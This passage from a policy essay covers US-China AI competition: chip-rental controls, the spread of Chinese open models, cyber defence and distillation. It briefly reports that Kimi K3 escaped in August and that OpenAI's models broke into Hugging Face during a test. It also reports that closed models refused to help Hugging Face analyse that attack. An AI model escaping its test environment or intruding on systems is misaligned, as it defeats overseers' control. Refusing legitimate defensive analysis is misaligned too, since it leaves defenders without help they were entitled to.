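Chinese firms could also rent access to American chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of selling them remote access. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware while developing K3 and also distilled American models. If the hardware allegation is true, K3 is weak evidence that a lab can reach the frontier without American chips.

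The US government restricted large chip rentals on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing limits. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to split one large rental among several buildings.

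Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered buyers, and tightens checks on chip designs that outside firms send to manufacturers such as TSMC. McGuire had warned in June that a Chinese company could use a front company in Malaysia to get its chips made by one of these manufacturers.

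Moonshot expects the rule to hurt if the government enforces it strictly. If it loses all overseas compute, it expects the time between major releases to grow from its usual six months or so to 12 months or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay would matter even if Moonshot's models were just as good on release day. If American labs improve steadily, a model that starts six months behind will be a year behind if its successor arrives in six months, and 18 months behind if the successor takes a year.

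The gap may have stayed narrow partly because Chinese labs could still use American chips abroad. This is the best available answer to Zakaria, although Schneider did not give it in July. But the evidence is thin. Moonshot's forecast is for a complete loss of access, and the grace period for existing services runs until February 2027. SemiAnalysis expects that labs may respond by training in China and running their models overseas. That would be a sensible use of scarce chips, because training takes less compute than serving many users.

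Open weights also help with training, because any lab can start from another's published model and avoid some of the cost of building its own. The controls have raised training costs and probably slowed the Chinese labs, but those labs have still come within about six months of the frontier. If the gap grows in 2027, Schneider's side will have much better evidence than it has now.

### Running the models

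Schneider's argument is strongest on inference. Moonshot had enough compute to train K3 but not enough to keep accepting subscribers after the launch. That halt in subscriptions is what one would expect if training a good model is easier for a Chinese lab than serving it, though one busy launch doesn't prove a permanent shortage, and Moonshot was selling access to K3.1 Pro by October. Schneider also said that Moonshot gets all its compute from Alibaba, which has its own models to run.

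Publishing K3's weights lets companies abroad run the model on chips that Moonshot could not buy, and the licence may bring Moonshot some money from the largest hosts. Schneider thought Microsoft's cloud might run K3 more cheaply than Alibaba's, because it is better managed and has access to cheaper chips. Open weights therefore get around the controls for Moonshot's foreign users, but they don't add to China's chip supply or its capacity to run AI at home.

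The controls may also encourage labs to publish their weights. Kyle Chan told Scientific American that the chip restrictions don't fully explain why Chinese developers favour open weights, but that limited compute makes the approach more attractive. Schneider's explanation, that the early models were too weak to sell, fits the first releases better than it fits K3, which had more customers than Moonshot could serve. The November rule could strengthen the incentive. As written, it covers compute that data centres provide to Chinese companies, but apparently not a Chinese model that an American host runs for its own customers. If Moonshot can't rent enough chips abroad, it has another reason to let other companies run its models.

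## The global spread of Chinese models and the choices for US policy

Developers now download Chinese open models more often than American ones. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million.

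Download counts don't show how widely a model is deployed, however. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so an automated software test that fetches the same small model every night is counted each time, while a bank that copies a large model to its own servers and uses it for years may be counted once. This inflates the figures for small models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of the site's all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent. Very large models like Kimi K3 therefore barely affect the totals, and China's lead in downloads comes mostly from small Qwen models.

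Newer figures are harder to interpret. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported that Qwen passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The Google and Meta numbers come from Hugging Face, but it isn't clear where the 3 billion comes from. That averages 500 million a month, over three times what Lambert and Brand counted in February, when a new Qwen release was already lifting downloads. Alibaba may be including other download sites, or types of model that Lambert and Brand leave out.

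Derivative models, which developers make by altering existing ones, are better evidence of what people build on. By Lambert and Brand's count, 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models. In August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and Constellation Research quotes it as saying that 180 to 210 more appear every day. But many derivatives are only compressed copies of the original model. Lambert and Brand exclude these copies, and Hugging Face apparently doesn't. Also, 85.6 per cent of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total.

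Hosting services come closest to measuring real use, because they count the tokens that models process. On OpenRouter, the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Those figures cover only the ten most popular open models each month and leave out companies that run open models on their own hardware. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track.

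### Whether adoption gives China leverage

Schneider doubts that this adoption gives Beijing much power over the models' users. In their Council on Foreign Relations interview, Mallaby compared Xi's offer of open models to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building roads, ports and railways abroad. Schneider found the analogy "kind of weird". Roads can earn tolls and ports bring in Chinese shipping, so both tie a country's economy to China's. A country that replaces Nokia's network equipment with Huawei's is similarly locked in. But anyone who downloads a model can retrain it or switch to another.

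He also argued that China can export its models but not the data centres to run them. Huawei makes too few chips, he said, and China gains more by using them at home than by building a data centre in Zambia "so then Zambia would like us". He said Europe might be an exception if Chinese companies could earn more there. He thought it odd for a country to decide that it can't trust America and then trust China instead of building its own models. He acknowledged that building them is difficult, partly because American labs can pay a country's best engineers more than a local start-up can.

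The House Homeland Security Committee disagrees and compares the models to Huawei. After a congressional warning in 2012, small rural carriers kept buying Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions. The comparison explains well why Chinese models spread, but models should be much easier to remove than radio equipment. The main burden would fall on companies that have trained a Chinese model further, such as Cursor, which would have to repeat its training on a new base model.

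OpenRouter's figures suggest that customers who haven't done such work switch quickly. Meta had 37.4 per cent of open-model tokens in January 2025 and had dropped out of the top ten by August. DeepSeek fell from 75.6 per cent in June to 31.1 per cent the following January, while a new model from the phone maker Xiaomi went from nothing to 27.2 per cent in about a month. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, and after Meta's decline customers mostly moved from one Chinese model to another.

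Developers who build on a model seem more loyal. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, despite few new releases. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) argues that this kind of habit benefits China because wide adoption leads to improvements that attract more users. Alibaba also sells Qwen through its cloud to companies in South-East Asia and Africa, according to Rai. Those customers may face the usual cloud lock-in, and they are an exception to Schneider's claim that China will export only the models, though it is unclear how large an exception.

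China could also gain influence through the models' answers, even without lock-in. Chinese regulators test models mainly for political content, so labs have good reason to train them to give acceptable answers, and the effects of that training stay in the weights. A skilled company that knows what to look for can remove those effects with further training, but a school or ministry that uses the model unmodified probably won't. The House committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in how Chinese models behave.

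Beijing also wants goodwill abroad. Irene Zhang told ChinaTalk that much of Xi's July speech was clearly meant for the Global South, and Lily Ottinger learned on her tour of Chinese labs that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan with its national AI initiative. China also established a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum* discusses it as part of Beijing's pitch for a different model of global AI development. Xi's Davos speech had already made Schneider sceptical of such promises.

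Schneider is probably right that China can't do much to coerce a country that runs downloaded weights on its own machines. But this also weakens his point about trust, because a country doesn't have to trust China to use a model that China can't take away. Washington briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, and Mallaby said that Europeans wanted an alternative they could rely on.

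### Repairing software before the open models catch up

Schneider wants America to keep its lead partly for defence. If American models can find software flaws first, companies can fix those flaws before a Chinese open model can exploit them. Attackers would then face "much more hardened targets". Even if a future Kimi K4 were as good as the best Claude model, he argued, China's Ministry of State Security would have a tenth or even a hundredth as many chips to hack with. Cybersecurity experts had told him to expect an awkward two or three years, after which better monitoring and cleaner code would favour the defenders.

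The defenders may not get that long. If K3.1 Pro turns out to match Mythos at hacking, they had only seven months, from April to November 2026. Flaws can also go unfixed long after they are found. Ottinger said on the ChinaTalk podcast that serious bugs in Microsoft's code had sat in a spreadsheet for eight years before someone exploited them.

Mallaby objected that American companies do business all over the world, so America would have to secure French banks as well as its own. Schneider joked that intelligence would be too cheap to meter, and then that everyone could just keep their money in American banks. His serious answer conceded much of Mallaby's point. He said large, well-run governments would cope, but he worried about places like the central banks of Nigeria and Kenya.

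Mallaby also recalled the terrorists who tried to kill Margaret Thatcher saying afterwards that they only had to be lucky once, while she had to be lucky every time. Schneider replied that hacking used to need almost no equipment, but that attackers will now need a data centre and millions of dollars' worth of chips. He hopes that as models grow, the cost will rule out everyone except states. But compression can lower that cost by reducing the hardware needed to run a model, and The AI Wire reports that volunteers already publish compressed versions of open models with up to about 2.8 trillion parameters. Criminals can also rent chips or steal access to them.

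Mallaby argued that a better American model might not protect people from biological weapons, because people walking through a shopping mall can't be patched the way software can. Schneider said he didn't have a good answer and suggested inviting another guest. His argument for repairing software first therefore applies only to cyberattacks.

### Waiting for Beijing

These dangers made Mallaby want an agreement with China on open-weight models soon. He thought it made no sense to slow American labs while Chinese ones carried on, and the Trump administration had already told OpenAI and Anthropic to limit who got their newest models. Schneider advised patience. He said a settlement is much easier when both sides agree on the problem, and Beijing doesn't yet share Washington's view of it. If Washington pushed now, it might have to offer concessions for something China would later do in its own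 interest.

He cited the precedent of climate change, which the Chinese government convinced itself was a problem during the 2010s. He thought a Chinese model that broke out of its test environment or leaked party documents would have a similar effect. He gave a 70 per cent chance that such incidents would happen and the state would respond, and a 30 per cent chance that better safety techniques would prevent them, in which case things might be fine anyway. He told Mallaby, "You may not even need your global summit".

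Waiting for an incident to change Beijing's mind is risky because, if a published model causes it, everyone who copied the model will still have it. K3's escape in August had no visible effect on Beijing. The US and Chinese governments have since started talking without a shared scare of the kind Schneider described. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents, which is far short of an agreement on open weights.

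### Distillation and the levers against Chinese labs

Schneider told Mallaby that the administration was starting to recognise that it had ways to slow Chinese AI. It could put the labs on sanctions lists, sue them, or make it illegal for Americans to do business with them. He had just paid Kimi $20 to try its model, and said it would be "a big thing" if that became a crime. He did not say which of these measures Washington should take.

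Schneider was clearer that American companies had a legitimate complaint. When Mallaby said that all labs, including American ones, distil each other's models, Schneider answered that his brother can take $20 out of his wallet but a stranger on the subway can't. Mallaby doubted that a ban on payments would matter to labs that hardly try to make money. A ban might matter more than he thought, because large hosting companies need an agreement with Moonshot to offer K3, and a ban could force them to stop offering it.

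The White House had already accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026). Schneider had a feeling that something would happen within weeks, but the government mostly issued warnings. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA described China's distillation tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026).

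Diplomacy is one reason for the restraint. Even before K3, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

American labs have done more themselves. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing the conversation history in ways that expose a model's reasoning, and started charging for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports Anthropic's claim that its measures cut extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99 percent. The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It acknowledged that its defences cost it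 revenue and may inconvenience honest customers, and it asked other American companies to adopt similar ones so that distillers don't move to a less protected service.

The House committee believes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If so, the crackdown on distillation should weaken the next Chinese releases. But the crackdown came within weeks of the new limits on renting chips, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two as jointly putting pressure on Chinese developers, so it will be hard to tell which one is responsible if those releases are weaker.

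### Restriction, testing and American open models

By December 2026 the United States had restricted Chinese labs' access to chips much more than Americans' access to Chinese models. Private companies could still use the models. In October, two members of Congress introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese models and software built on them out of the federal government. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would do something similar for the Defense Department. In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) covered the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed. In early December, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still considering chip controls for the bill. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026)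 calls for Congress to pass a separate bill aimed at distillation.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-rental rule | Limits large rentals of advanced chips to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026, with a grace period for existing services |
| Entity List designations over distillation | Would restrict exports to the accused labs | None by mid-October 2026 |
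| China FIREWALL Act | Would ban federal use of Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Would ban Defense Department use of models from ten Chinese developers, and of their derivatives | Proposed; Congress was still working on the bill in early December |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Would target distillation of American models | Proposed, as of mid-November 2026 |

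The rules on derivatives would affect a lot of American software. The Pentagon apparently couldn't buy Cursor's Composer 2, because it is built on a model from Moonshot, one of the ten developers named in the defence bill. Most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters are also built on Chinese ones, according to The AI Wire.

A wider ban would take a useful tool away from defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safety rules made them refuse. It used GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

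Governments could also test every powerful model, including Chinese ones. They could then warn defenders about what a model can do and advise American hosts not to offer it, though they can't stop a foreign lab from publishing weights. Schneider thinks someone has to do this work, but doubts that the existing institutes can. By his figures, the American one has about $10 million a year and the British one $50 million. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body, which Mallaby suggested industry could fund. Schneider called this "a really hard design problem", because the body would take the blame for any disaster and so would tend to be too cautious.

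The House committee's recommendations start with building an American alternative, which Nathan Lambert has campaigned for since August 2025 through the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). By his count, newer American developers such as Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM had about 56 million combined downloads by March 2026, a small fraction of Qwen's total. His figures also show that developers will switch to a good American model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by late May, more than any Chinese model above 100 billion parameters, although it is much smaller and easier to run than the largest Chinese models.

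More American models have followed. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested about $800 million, released the 501-billion-parameter Beam in early October, two months before Amazon's Ergo. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggested that the United States could have the smartest open models again in 2026. That had not happened by early December, as Ergo was behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Lambert's own assessment. American open models would give foreign governments another hedge and reduce developers' reliance on Qwen, but a powerful American model, like a Chinese one, could not be recalled after release.

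Schneider did not say in either of his July 2026 conversations whether Washington should pay for American open models or press the labs to release them. On the ChinaTalk podcast, he argued for a world of free models but did not say who should make them. Zakaria, not Schneider, brought up supporting the developers, and he didn't want to talk about "giving welfare to the labs".
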